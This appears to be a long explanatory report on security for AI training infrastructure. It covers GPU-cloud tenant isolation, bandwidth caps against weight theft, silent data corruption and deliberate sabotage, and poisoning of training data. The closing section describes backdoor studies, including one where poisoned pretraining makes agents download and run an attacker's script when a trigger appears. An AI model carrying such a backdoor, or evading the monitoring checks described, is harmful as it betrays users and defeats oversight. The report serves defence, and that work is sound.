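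- **Management keys.** Switches and cards accept changes only from a sender with the right key. Most operators use one key for the whole network, according to Oracle, whereas Oracle gives each device its own and replaces it daily. A locked firewall on customers' cards blocks the packets an impostor would need to act as subnet manager, and rate limits keep customers from flooding the real one.

This is Oracle's account of its own design, so it is better evidence of what is possible than of how well any given cluster runs. The map also creates a risk, because if an automatic update sent a wrong map to every cluster, the subnet managers would shut off healthy links. Changes to the map therefore need a staged release, like any other change.

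### Slowing down a neighbour

A tenant who cannot read a neighbour's data may still be able to slow the neighbour's work. In *MTRDMA*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran two tenants on one 100-gigabit network card. The first was sending data at 91.5 gigabits per second when the second opened 100 connections and sent tiny messages over them. The first tenant's speed fell to 3.3 gigabits per second, although the link was carrying only about 38 in total. A network card keeps the details of its connections in a small, fast memory of about two megabytes. The details of the second tenant's connections displaced those of the first, so the card had to fetch them repeatedly from the server's main memory.

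Wang and colleagues wrote software that refuses new connections once a tenant reaches its quota. In their tests it cut the loss under this kind of attack from 94.5% to 0.08%. The quota check runs inside the tenant's own program, so a hostile tenant can bypass it, leaving only a coarser cap in the operating system. The method also does not cover virtual machines that control the card directly. The slowdown starts somewhere between 50 and 100 connections per port, so ten tenants sharing a port could safely have about five each. Many large jobs need more than that, which is a good reason to give them whole servers.

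Chip-to-chip networks have a similar problem. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) notes that neither blocking access between tenants nor using separate traffic classes guarantees a tenant a minimum speed. Giving a tenant its own links or switches isolates it more strongly, but those links go unused whenever that tenant is idle.

### A container escape that outlived its patch

Many cloud providers run several customers' containers on one server. To let containers use GPUs, they install Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which runs a setup program on the server with full administrator rights before each container starts. That program accepted settings from the container's files, so a malicious container could make it load the attacker's code. The attacker could then control the whole server and read or change every other customer's data on it.

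The flaw affected every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.7 and scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity, according to *NVIDIAScape* by Wiz, the security company that found it. Wiz reported it on 17 May 2025, and Nvidia published its security bulletin on 15 July. CISA noted in the flaw's public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, that there was no known exploitation as of 18 July, but that was probably too early to mean much.

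Wiz recommends first patching servers that run containers from outsiders. The attack arrives inside the container, so patching internet-facing servers first does not help. Operators who cannot upgrade at once can switch off the vulnerable step. Wiz had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit a year earlier, so another is likely. Wiz also advises operators never to rely on containers alone and to put at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, between customers.

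About a year after the fix, the research company SemiAnalysis tested cloud providers for this flaw. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that at several providers the testers escaped their container and took control of the surrounding virtual machine, where they stopped. If those providers had used containers without virtual machines, the same escape would have given the testers control of the physical server.

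### What SemiAnalysis found at smaller clouds

"Neoclouds" are newer, mostly smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all rent from them. Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers, using only publicly known flaws and the access of an ordinary customer. It notified the providers, and in every case either verified the fix or received written confirmation of one. SemiAnalysis mostly describes individual cases, so its tests are better evidence that these faults occur than of how common they are.

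Two cases involved InfiniBand keys. One provider had created a separate partition for the testers but left the default partition open, so the testers could see 532 names and endpoints on the network, including those of other customers. At a second provider, the testers' machines were full members of the default partition, a setting Oracle avoids. The testers could see 80 machines but could not get their own four to reach each other. This provider had also set no key to protect device settings, and blamed the rush to deliver the machines.

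Some providers ran a single control plane or monitoring system for all their tenants. One provider's dashboard showed each customer only its own data, but the key the dashboard used gave access to every customer's logs, including those of banks and a national intelligence agency. Another provider shared one Kubernetes control plane between tenants and ran software more than two years out of date. The testers built a working attack in an afternoon and used it to run code in a second account they owned.

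Another customer on that shared system served AI models to the public. An attacker there could have read users' questions and changed the answers. Many programmers now let AI agents run commands without asking first, so the attacker could also have used a changed answer to take over a user's computer.

SemiAnalysis also found management networks that customers could reach, and at least one server with an exposed network card. Nvidia's BlueField network cards contain a small computer that often enforces the separation between tenants. The default settings treat the server's administrator as trusted, and on a rented server that is the tenant. A tenant who gets into the card can tamper with the rules meant to contain them. Reinstalling the server's software leaves the card's software unchanged, so the provider has to reinstall that too before the next customer arrives.

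Nanos and colleagues call a design bad if a single mistake exposes one customer's data to another. This is a useful test for buyers because every provider will make mistakes. The largest AI companies respond by renting whole servers and giving the provider's staff very little access. Smaller customers may not have the bargaining power to demand these terms.

### What an auditor would check

To check tenant separation, an auditor needs two test accounts with the provider and permission to attack one from the other. Reviewing written policies is not enough, since several of these providers probably had good ones.

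| Weakness | Check | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Container escape | Read the toolkit version on every server, and run a harmless test container | Version 1.17.8 or later, with a virtual machine or separate server for each customer |
| Wrong InfiniBand keys | List every device visible from a tenant's server | Only that tenant's devices appear |
| Copied identifiers | Change a test card's identifier to that of another test card | The altered card loses its link and the other keeps working |
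| Shared dashboards | Use the dashboard's own key to query the data behind it | Only that tenant's records come back |
| Open management network | Try to reach server controllers from a tenant's machine | No reply |
| Exposed network card | Look for a path from the server to the card's internal computer, and ask for reinstallation records | No path, and a clean installation between customers |
| Noisy neighbour | Open many connections from one account while measuring the other's speed | Little change in speed |

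Some of these checks can run automatically. Nvidia sells management software for InfiniBand with a preset security profile for clouds that rent whole servers, and a tool that checks the settings and reports a score with suggested fixes. An auditor can ask for that report and its history. The score does not cover risks outside the InfiniBand network, such as a shared dashboard or an old container toolkit.

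### Encrypting traffic within and between sites

The MACsec standard encrypts traffic separately on each link and protects most connections between data centres. The equipment at each end of a link decrypts the traffic, so the operator has to trust every switch along the way. IPsec encrypts traffic from end to end across many links. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC*, written by a vendor of encryption hardware, recommends keeping both and adding a third method inside AI networks.

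The third method is part of Ultra Ethernet, a 2025 standard for AI networks. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) describes groups of machines, called secure domains, that share an encryption key. The network cards encrypt and authenticate the traffic, so a compromised switch cannot read it, or alter it without being detected. The protection is optional, so an auditor has to confirm that it is on. It adds 28 to 32 bytes to each packet, which is under 1% of a 4,096-byte packet but about a quarter of a 128-byte one.

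Keys must be replaced often at these speeds. Depending on the security assumptions, one key can safely protect between about 134 million and 24 billion packets. A card sending 4,096-byte packets at 800 gigabits per second would reach the lower limit in five and a half seconds and the upper one in about 17 minutes. The standard therefore lets cards derive new keys automatically. Every member of a domain starts from the same key, so an intruder in one machine may be able to read the whole domain's traffic. For this reason, an operator should give each sensitive job its own domain.

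Encryption does not stop anyone from cutting a cable, so an operator that needs the link to stay up also has to buy a second route and check that the two routes don't share a trench or a bridge.

### The SL5 draft's network rules

Thiergart and colleagues go much further than any commercial cloud. Their draft standard has four main network rules:

1. **No external connections.** The network on which a company develops and uses its most sensitive models has no link to the internet or any other outside network. It may include several sites joined by encrypted links.
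2. **Two encryptors in series.** Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one does not expose it.
3. **Weights in one building.** The machines that handle the weights sit in a "weight enclave", an isolated part of the network inside a single facility. A company may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly over a network.
4. **A physical limit on outbound traffic.** Hardware caps how fast data can leave an enclave, so the cap still works if an intruder controls the software. Anything too large for the limit travels on encrypted drives.

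The second rule makes theft harder but reduces availability, while running two different systems side by side does the opposite. If each encryptor is out of service 0.1% of the time and a failure of either blocks the link, the link is down for about 17 hours a year, compared with about nine with a single encryptor. A second, independent link with its own pair of encryptors would cut the time with no connection to about two minutes a year. The draft doesn't specify how to build such backups.

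### What a traffic limit achieves

The reasoning behind the limit is simple. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) puts it, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. The time needed to send a file is

time = 8 × size in bytes / speed in bits per second

| Outbound limit | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
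| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

At a gigabit per second, a thief could finish copying the weights overnight. At a megabit per second, the theft would take 93 days even if the thief used the entire connection, and defenders would have that long to notice. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how a thief could shorten this time by compressing the weights. Shrinking them to a tenth of their size would cut the 93 days to about nine. The operator should therefore base the bandwidth limit on the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing.

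The limit works only if the useful output is much smaller than the weights, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. If a token takes four bytes and each user receives 50 tokens a second, one megabit per second would serve about 600 people at once, which may be enough for a research team. A public service with a million simultaneous users would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and at that rate a terabyte could leave in 83 minutes.

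Text compresses much better than weights, so compressing the model's answers allows a tighter limit on outbound traffic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests letting the most capable model answer only short questions from a weaker one, which then writes the full reply. The SL5 draft similarly has the strong model send a plan to weaker models outside the enclave, which carry it out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic already limits outbound traffic, and recommends letting messages leave a server only in reply to an incoming request.

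A traffic limit does not protect small secrets. A 100-kilobyte description of a new training method would take less than a second to send at one megabit per second. The limit also does little against sabotage, because a command that ruins a training run can be a few bytes long and travels inward.

### Training across several sites

These rules could prevent Microsoft from training one model at several sites, as it plans to do. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and its gradients take two bytes each, or two terabytes in all. If two sites exchanged them every ten seconds, the link would have to carry 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. Under a limit of one megabit per second, a single exchange would take about six months. But if an enclave had a link fast enough for training, an attacker could use it to copy out all the weights in seconds.

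Thiergart and colleagues propose, in what they call a speculative idea, that each site train separately with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Couriers would carry the gradients between sites once a day on encrypted drives. Driving the 700 miles between Wisconsin and Atlanta takes about 12 hours, so a daily exchange is possible. But a run with ten-second steps would take 8,640 steps between deliveries, and the two sites' copies of the model would diverge. Whether training can tolerate that depends on the method. The drives would also be a new target for thieves.

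The draft's other option is to relax the rule if someone can show that long-distance links are safe from attack by a state. Encryptors that the NSA certifies for classified traffic meet a higher standard than the draft requires, but a company would need the government's help to get them. Thiergart and colleagues have asked outside experts for evidence on whether several encryptors in series would be enough.

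Until that evidence exists, a company aiming for SL5 would have to train its most secret model in one place and use its other sites for work that does not need those weights. This protects the weights better, but losing that one building would stop the training run.

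## Making sure the computation is correct

Isolation keeps intruders away from the chips, but a chip that nobody has tampered with can still produce a wrong result. Silent data corruption raises no error, so the program continues as if the result were correct. Engineers can spend weeks looking for a software bug that does not exist before they suspect the hardware.

### Where wrong numbers come from

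A GPU mostly multiplies and adds, and a flaw in the circuits that do this directly changes the result. Control circuits, which send data to the arithmetic units, can fail and skip an operation. The small on-chip buffers can garble data on its way in or out.

The flaw may be present from manufacture or develop with use. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from the clusters of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Testing before deployment caught only a quarter of the defects, and another 40% appeared about a year after installation. The vendor's analysis suggests that heavy use slowly changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Radiation can also cause errors in a healthy chip, but this is fairly rare at ground level.

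Error-correcting code (ECC) protects memory well by storing a few extra bits with each piece of data, which let the hardware repair one wrong bit and detect two. Three or more wrong bits can go undetected. The bigger limitation is that ECC checks only whether data comes out of memory as it went in. If a faulty multiplier computes 6 × 7 as 40, the memory stores 40 and the check passes.

Zheng and colleagues ruled out memory as a source of the errors they saw. But in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, another ByteDance study, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced one faulty machine to a single flipped bit in GPU memory, which ECC should have repaired. Both teams found the usual instruments of little help. On the defective GPUs Zheng's team examined, ECC counts, temperatures and clock speeds looked the same as on healthy ones, so an operator has to check the results of the computation.

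### How one wrong number reaches every chip

How far one chip's wrong gradient shifts the shared average, and with it every chip's weights, depends on which bit is wrong. Computers store these numbers much like scientific notation, as some digits multiplied by a power of two. In bfloat16, a common format for training, eight of the 16 bits hold the power, or exponent. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, give the effect of flipping exponent bit j from 0 to 1, counting from j = 0:

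new value = old value × 2^(2^j)

Suppose 10,000 chips each calculate a gradient of 0.000001, and a fault on one of them flips bit 4 of the exponent, multiplying its value by 65,536 to about 0.066. The average over all the chips is then about 7.5 times the correct value. Flipping the top exponent bit would instead multiply the faulty value by about 3 × 10³⁸, an error too large for averaging over any realistic number of chips to correct.

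Training software usually limits the damage from a wrong value by gradient clipping, which scales down all the gradients when their combined size exceeds a set limit. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that if one wrong value makes the combined size infinite, the scaling factor becomes the limit divided by infinity, or zero, and clipping erases every gradient in the step. The weights still change, because the software also follows a running average of earlier gradients, but the step adds no new information. Their experiments used a single GPU, but on a large cluster the same rule would discard every chip's work for that step.

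### How often it happens

The two older figures include only the silent corruption that engineers noticed. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that it caused six interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3, or 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions. Google estimated that it affected the training of its first Gemini models every one to two weeks.

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a system that immediately repeats any training step with suspicious measurements. The system repeated about 0.25% of steps, and hardware had corrupted 6% of those, or about one in 6,700 steps overall.

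Lei and colleagues then checked calculations continuously during production training. Over 35 million GPU-hours, their system AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, only three of which had shown up as training failures. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, close to Google's earlier estimate. A job on 480,000 chips, roughly the total at Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, would have one about every four hours. This extrapolation is crude because chip designs differ and because the rate fell as ByteDance removed bad GPUs, from 13 incidents in the first half of the period to five in the second.

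### What a defect does to the output

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates. Each run held one point in the circuit permanently at 0 or 1 while the simulated GPU executed one of 63 small test programs. The runs took more than three million simulator-hours in total. About 25,000 of them gave wrong output without raising an error, and another 28,000 hung or raised an error.

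The silent cases contained about 600 million wrong values. About 51% of these were zeros, which a control fault tends to leave when an operation never happens. Another 48% were wrong numbers that looked ordinary, most with several flipped bits. Only 1% were infinities or NaN ("not a number", the marker a computer stores for an invalid result), although training software checks for these most often.

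That 1% is a share of wrong values, not of faults. The average silent run produced about 24,000 wrong values, so a check for NaN could catch well over 1% of faults. The three visible failures among ByteDance's 18 incidents also suggest this. The study covers only one kind of permanent defect and doesn't estimate how often such defects occur in service.

### Which errors fade and which last

To see how bit flips affect a model, Altenbernd and colleagues trained language models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters (weights) and deliberately flipped bits during matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing time. Flips in the exponent had a measurable effect, but flips in the sign or the low-order digits did not. In Tung's simulations, flips were more common in the low-order digits, so many real bit flips are probably harmless. However, Altenbernd's team did not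 test zeros, the most common error in those simulations.

Faults in the forward pass of a training step, when the model makes its predictions, mostly caused brief jumps in the loss, the measure of how wrong the predictions are. The same kind of fault in the backward pass, which calculates the gradients, could set back the model's training. On the smallest model, the loss fell to 4.30 after 1,000 steps without faults. It ended at 7.38 with a fault in every step, 4.77 with a fault in one step in ten, and 4.30 with a fault in one step in a thousand.

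A longer test ran for 10,000 steps on all three sizes, with a fault about every 100 steps that lasted one to five steps. The final loss was 0.08 to 0.12 higher than in healthy runs. The healthy runs had reached the same loss 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by roughly 30 to 40 steps. The researchers introduced faults in the most damaging places and far more often than they occur in real clusters, so this stress test does not predict how much progress a real training run would lose.

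Xia and colleagues compared the effects of faults in different parts of a language model. The model uses queries and keys to set how much weight each earlier word gets, and values to carry the words' content. In two models of about 130 million parameters, they flipped four bits in each of 100,000 numbers during 1% of training steps. Faults in the values caused large jumps in the loss, which later training mostly repaired. Faults in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest gap in loss at the end, because the model had been learning from the wrong words.

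| Where the fault strikes | Immediate sign | Effect by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Low-order digits, in the forward or backward pass | None | None that Altenbernd's team could measure |
| Values and most other forward calculations | Large jump in the loss | Mostly fades |
| Queries and keys | Very small | Lasting |
| Exponents in the backward pass | Very large gradients | Lasting setback |
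| Any result that becomes NaN | Training halts | None, if engineers restart from a good checkpoint |

The two studies disagree somewhat about the forward pass, which Altenbernd's team found fairly robust. Xia's team corrupted many more numbers at a time and compared the result with the normal variation between healthy runs, so it could detect smaller lasting effects. Neither result necessarily holds for models hundreds of times larger. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, an *IEEE Micro* article based on experiments with real faulty hardware, found that the damage depended strongly on how stable the training was to begin with.

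### Screening machines

Operators test GPUs before putting them to work, and this removes the plainly broken ones. It misses most of the subtle faults. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs in Zheng's study. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's thorough diagnostics, which take hours, on eight machines that had already corrupted training, and the diagnostics flagged two. (All eight had passed screening when they arrived, so the easy cases were already gone.)

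The tests miss these faults because a defective chip can give wrong answers only for certain operations on certain numbers. One GPU that Zheng's team examined failed only when its inputs fell within particular ranges. Some defects showed up every time the team replayed the original work, and others about once in 100 million replays. Lei's team ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU it knew to be faulty, and only one run gave a different result, so a single run would have missed the fault 98% of the time.

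*LLM-PRISM* notes that heavy training can also bring out defects that factory tests do not, so screening has to continue through a chip's life. The most useful test is probably the exact workload that exposed an earlier fault, so operators should save it. They should also distrust a passing result after a restart. One of ByteDance's GPUs passed every test after a reboot and was corrupting data again a month later.

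### Watching the loss and gradients

The next defence is an alarm that goes off when the loss or the size of the gradients jumps. It adds almost no overhead, since training software already records both. But these alarms found only a quarter of the defective GPUs in Zheng's comparison. When the team injected faults, the loss alarm caught 16% of them, on average 127 steps after the fault. Large models tolerate a good deal of error, which makes faults less harmful to the run but also harder to detect.

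Most alarms triggered by a jump in loss are false, because loss also jumps for ordinary reasons. Google's figures imply that about 94% of the steps it repeated were fine. Other faults cause errors far from their source. In one ByteDance case, a wrong token count crashed the program several operations later, at a correct line of code.

Altenbernd's team developed a better way to detect faults, which is to monitor the size of each change to the weights. When that size jumps, the software repeats the latest step. In the 10,000-step tests, this brought the final loss back to the healthy level and added about 1% to the training time. However, the team switched off the injected fault during the repeat, whereas every incident that AEGIS detected came from a lasting defect that recurred on the same GPU. It is therefore safer to repeat a suspicious step on a different machine.

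### Checksums inside the arithmetic

Matrix multiplication has a property that allows a cheap check. If C is the product of matrices A and B, then adding up each row of C must give the same answer as adding up each row of B first and multiplying A by those sums:

(A × B) × 1 = A × (B × 1)

A matrix product AB can be checked by comparing its row sums with A times the row sums of B. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with sums 41 and 93. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by those also gives 41 and 93. If a fault turned the 50 into a zero, the second row would add up to 43 and the check would fail. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications and the check takes only about n², so the check adds very little arithmetic for large matrices.

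Because bfloat16 holds only about two or three significant decimal digits, rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even on a healthy chip. A low alarm threshold therefore causes constant false alarms, while a high one misses real faults. Lei and colleagues worked around this by taking the sums inside the chip, where the hardware briefly holds results in a more precise format before rounding them. When the sums were taken after rounding, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger to be detected as well.

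AEGIS uses these checksums to find suspicious calculations and then repeats only those, when the chip would otherwise be idle. With every check running, it slowed training by at most 2.6%. In production, ByteDance checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications, which reduced the slowdown to 0.86%. AEGIS detected eight faulty machines, of which the vendor's tests had found two. Over the whole deployment, other methods also found one faulty GPU that AEGIS missed, because its errors were in a part of the calculation that AEGIS did not check.

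Rounding is not a problem in whole-number arithmetic, which many companies use to serve finished models more cheaply. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes exact checksums for this arithmetic that need no threshold. They identify the chip, the position of the wrong number and the size of the error, so software can repair the result immediately and take a deteriorating GPU out of service.

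### Why two healthy runs can differ

The simplest way to check a result is to calculate it again and compare. This works badly in ordinary training because two healthy runs from the same starting point rarely agree exactly. Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition, which can differ between runs. For example, if each result is rounded to three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

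Thousands of chips add their gradients in an order that depends on the network, and the communication software may change that order when a link fails. Zheng's team found that changing the network layout alone produced visible differences in the loss. Repeating the job on fewer GPUs changed the loss by more than a faulty GPU did, so rerunning a job on a small test cluster may not show whether a GPU was faulty.

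One response is to measure the normal variation between training runs. Xia's team ran healthy training several times and used the largest difference between final losses, about 0.0004 to 0.0005, as the threshold for calling a fault harmful. This works in a study, but small errors can go undetected.

The stronger response is to remove the variation. ByteDance fixes the random numbers, the order of communication and the exact version of each operation, so that a healthy repeat matches the original in every bit. Any difference is evidence of a hardware fault or a software bug. In ByteDance's measurements, fixing these changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%, although engineers often expect it to be slow. The company had to rewrite some of its operations to do this.

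### Repeating steps and duplicating work

Repeating a computation exactly lets an operator locate the bad chip as well as notice the error. Google's system repeats a suspicious step and compares checksums from each device, which identifies a failing chip within minutes. Finding one could take many hours on Google's earlier large runs.

ByteDance's SDCHunter, the system in Zheng's study, starts only after something else has raised an alarm. It splits the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data, and compares short fingerprints of the results where groups of chips pass work to one another. A mismatch identifies the suspect group, usually within 100 steps, and training resumes without it in under an hour. Engineers then repeat the work in more detail to find the individual GPU. The system had identified 40 defective GPUs when the study was written. It needs at least one healthy copy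 for comparison.

Running all the work twice detects errors without a separate alarm, and running it three times lets a majority vote correct them, but this takes two or three times the computing. Running everything twice on 480,000 chips would leave the output of 240,000, so no company is likely to do it for an entire run.

Partial duplication is much more attractive. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later, so it already does part of the work twice. AEGIS compares fingerprints of the two versions. This check adds almost no computation and found 12 of the 18 incidents. TrainSDC duplicates only the query and key calculations, because faults there last longest and are hardest to detect. It also compares the size of certain results between machines. During the backward pass, it multiplies the gradients by 2¹⁵, then divides them by the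 same factor at the end. Larger numbers have more exponent bits set to 1, so a bit flip tends to shrink them, which does less harm than enlarging them.

Xia and colleagues tested this on models of 1.2 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Unprotected training failed completely under the heaviest faults, while protected runs ended with a loss within 0.001 of that of a fault-free run. The protection added 1.65% to the running time of one model and 6.76% to the other. Its alarms caught only 71% and 63% of the forward-pass faults, but since the protected runs still ended so close to the fault-free loss, most of the missed faults evidently did little harm. In the same tests, Altenbernd's method had an overhead of 11% to 12%, compared with the 1% its developers measured. Overhead clearly depends a lot on the set-up, so an operator should measure it on its own jobs.

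| Defence | Extra cost | Result in the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Screening machines | Hours offline per machine | Found 2 of 8 faulty machines (Lei and colleagues) |
| Watching loss and gradients | Almost none | Found a quarter of defective GPUs (Zheng and colleagues) |
| Checksums and fingerprints | 0.86% to 2.6% | Found 8 of 8 faulty machines (Lei and colleagues) |
| Repeating steps after an alarm | Under 4% while diagnosing | Located 40 defective GPUs (Zheng and colleagues) |
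| Duplicating queries and keys, with two other checks | 1.65% to 6.76% | Kept training close to healthy (Xia and colleagues) |
| Duplicating everything | 100% or more | Detects any error that the two copies do not share |

An operator with a large training run should probably make it exactly repeatable first, because that makes the other checks work better. Checksums and fingerprints come next, with an overhead of 1% or 2%.

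### Errors that somebody hides

All of these defences assume that faults are accidents. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the standard example of damage designed to look accidental. According to The Hacker News (2026), it was meant to destroy Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. The worm changed the centrifuges' speed so that they wore out or broke, while showing the control room recordings of normal readings. For a long time, the operators saw no sign of an attacker even though their machines were failing.

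Fast16, which researchers at the security company SentinelOne described in 2026, is older and closer to the problem of AI training. It dates from 2005 and altered engineering software in memory so that precise calculations came out wrong. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) describes it as almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) reports that the code waited until a simulation had reached a certain point, then left small values alone, distorted larger ones and replaced the largest with a fixed figure. The exact target is still unknown, though Reversemode guesses the code was meant to make a material seem stronger than it was.

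Fast16 also spread through the network, so that every computer in the facility would make the same mistake. An engineer who doubted a result and reran the calculation on another computer there would have got the same wrong answer.

A saboteur of AI training could defeat most of the defences against accidental errors. Someone who can read the alarm threshold can keep errors below it. Faults in queries and keys do lasting damage while hardly changing the loss, so an attack there may go unnoticed, though none of these studies tested an attacker who adapts to the defences. Altered software running on every machine would pass a comparison between two halves of the cluster. The checksum misses changes that cancel out, such as adding 5 to one number in a row and subtracting 5 from another.

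The checker can close that last gap by multiplying by a column of random zeros and ones instead of a column of ones, and choosing the random column only after the chip has delivered its result. Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s that, with exact arithmetic, a wrong product passes this check at most half the time, so it has less than one chance in 1,000 of passing ten independent checks. The guarantee is weaker with rounded numbers because the check can't distinguish very small errors from rounding.

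Exact repetition helps more, because a difference in even one bit counts as a mismatch, so sabotage cannot stay below a tolerance threshold. The repeat has to run on machines that the saboteur does not control, with separate administrators and separately built copies of the software. The machines should use the same type of chip, because correct results may differ between types, but the chips should preferably come from a different delivery.

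### What random re-runs catch

The saboteur must also not know which steps the operator will repeat. Suppose that the operator picks a share r of steps at random and runs them again on trusted machines, and that a re-run always reveals an error. If k steps are wrong, then

chance of missing all of them = (1 − r)ᵏ

Re-running a random 1% of steps leaves a 0.7% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) that a fault present in every step goes undetected for 500 steps. It catches a single corrupted step only 1% of the time.

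| Corrupted steps | Chance that 1% re-runs miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 299 | 5% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

Random re-runs therefore work well against slow, steady degradation of the kind Stuxnet caused, but poorly against a single well-chosen act of sabotage or rare accidental errors. A chip that makes an error in one step in 1,000 would run for about 100,000 steps on average before a random re-run exposed it, so the checksums have to run all the time. Google instead repeats steps that look suspicious, which finds accidental errors more efficiently but doesn't help against an attacker who avoids looking suspicious.

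The operator can make better use of the same 1% by repeating part of every step. Suppose the run has 1,000 groups of chips, each holding a full copy of the model. Repeating the work of ten randomly chosen groups in every step takes as much computation as repeating every hundredth step in full. If altered software corrupts all the groups in a single step, the first method is certain to catch it and the second has a 1% chance. If it corrupts 100 groups, the chances are about 65% and 1%. If it corrupts only one group, both methods have a 1% chance.

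The checkers could be ten extra groups that receive the same weight updates as the others. Each working group should record a fingerprint of its result before the random draw, so that nobody can change the record afterwards. The averaging of gradients between groups needs its own check. The SL5 draft keeps the weights in one building, so the checkers would have to be there too, and their independence would depend on who runs them.

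When a re-run finds a mismatch, the operator has to go back to a checkpoint from before the first bad step, which may be much earlier than the step where the mismatch appeared. Re-running cannot detect bad training data or starting weights, because machines that work correctly will reproduce the same wrong result.

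## Protecting training data, code and model weights from tampering

Even if every chip calculates correctly, someone can still compromise a model in four ways:

- **Poisoned data.** An attacker adds examples that teach the model something its developer does not want.
- **Altered training code.** A changed line can skip a data filter or load an extra file of examples. The change may come from an insider or from a compromised software package.
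- **Changed weights.** An intruder edits a saved checkpoint.
- **A substituted model.** A server loads a different model from the one the company approved.

Tampering with training data, code or model weights can give a model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or file name. A backdoored programming assistant might write flawed code for one company and sound code for everyone else.

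### How little poisoned data can be enough

Language models first learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Post-training then uses smaller, selected sets of examples to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Pretraining is the easiest stage for outsiders to influence, because anyone can publish a web page.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the pretraining data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al.). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250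 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The attack worked on every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, a later stage of training, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

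These experiments do not show that 250 documents are enough to teach any behaviour to any model. Gibberish is easy to teach, and the leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters. The team did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a related test, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result does not prove that so few documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

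*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, an October 2026 follow-up by Hu, Hu and colleagues, tested a more dangerous behaviour through the whole training process. The researchers trained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. One trigger was a string of rare symbols, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear on that company's machines without the attacker's help.

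| Model size (parameters) | Success with a file path | Success with rare symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate per attempt is lower. The poisoning did not show up in general benchmarks, where the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

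This backdoor needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish one, about 500,000, or 0.1% of the data. With 2,500, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run with the weaker trigger, and Hu and colleagues did not test the stronger trigger at lower doses.

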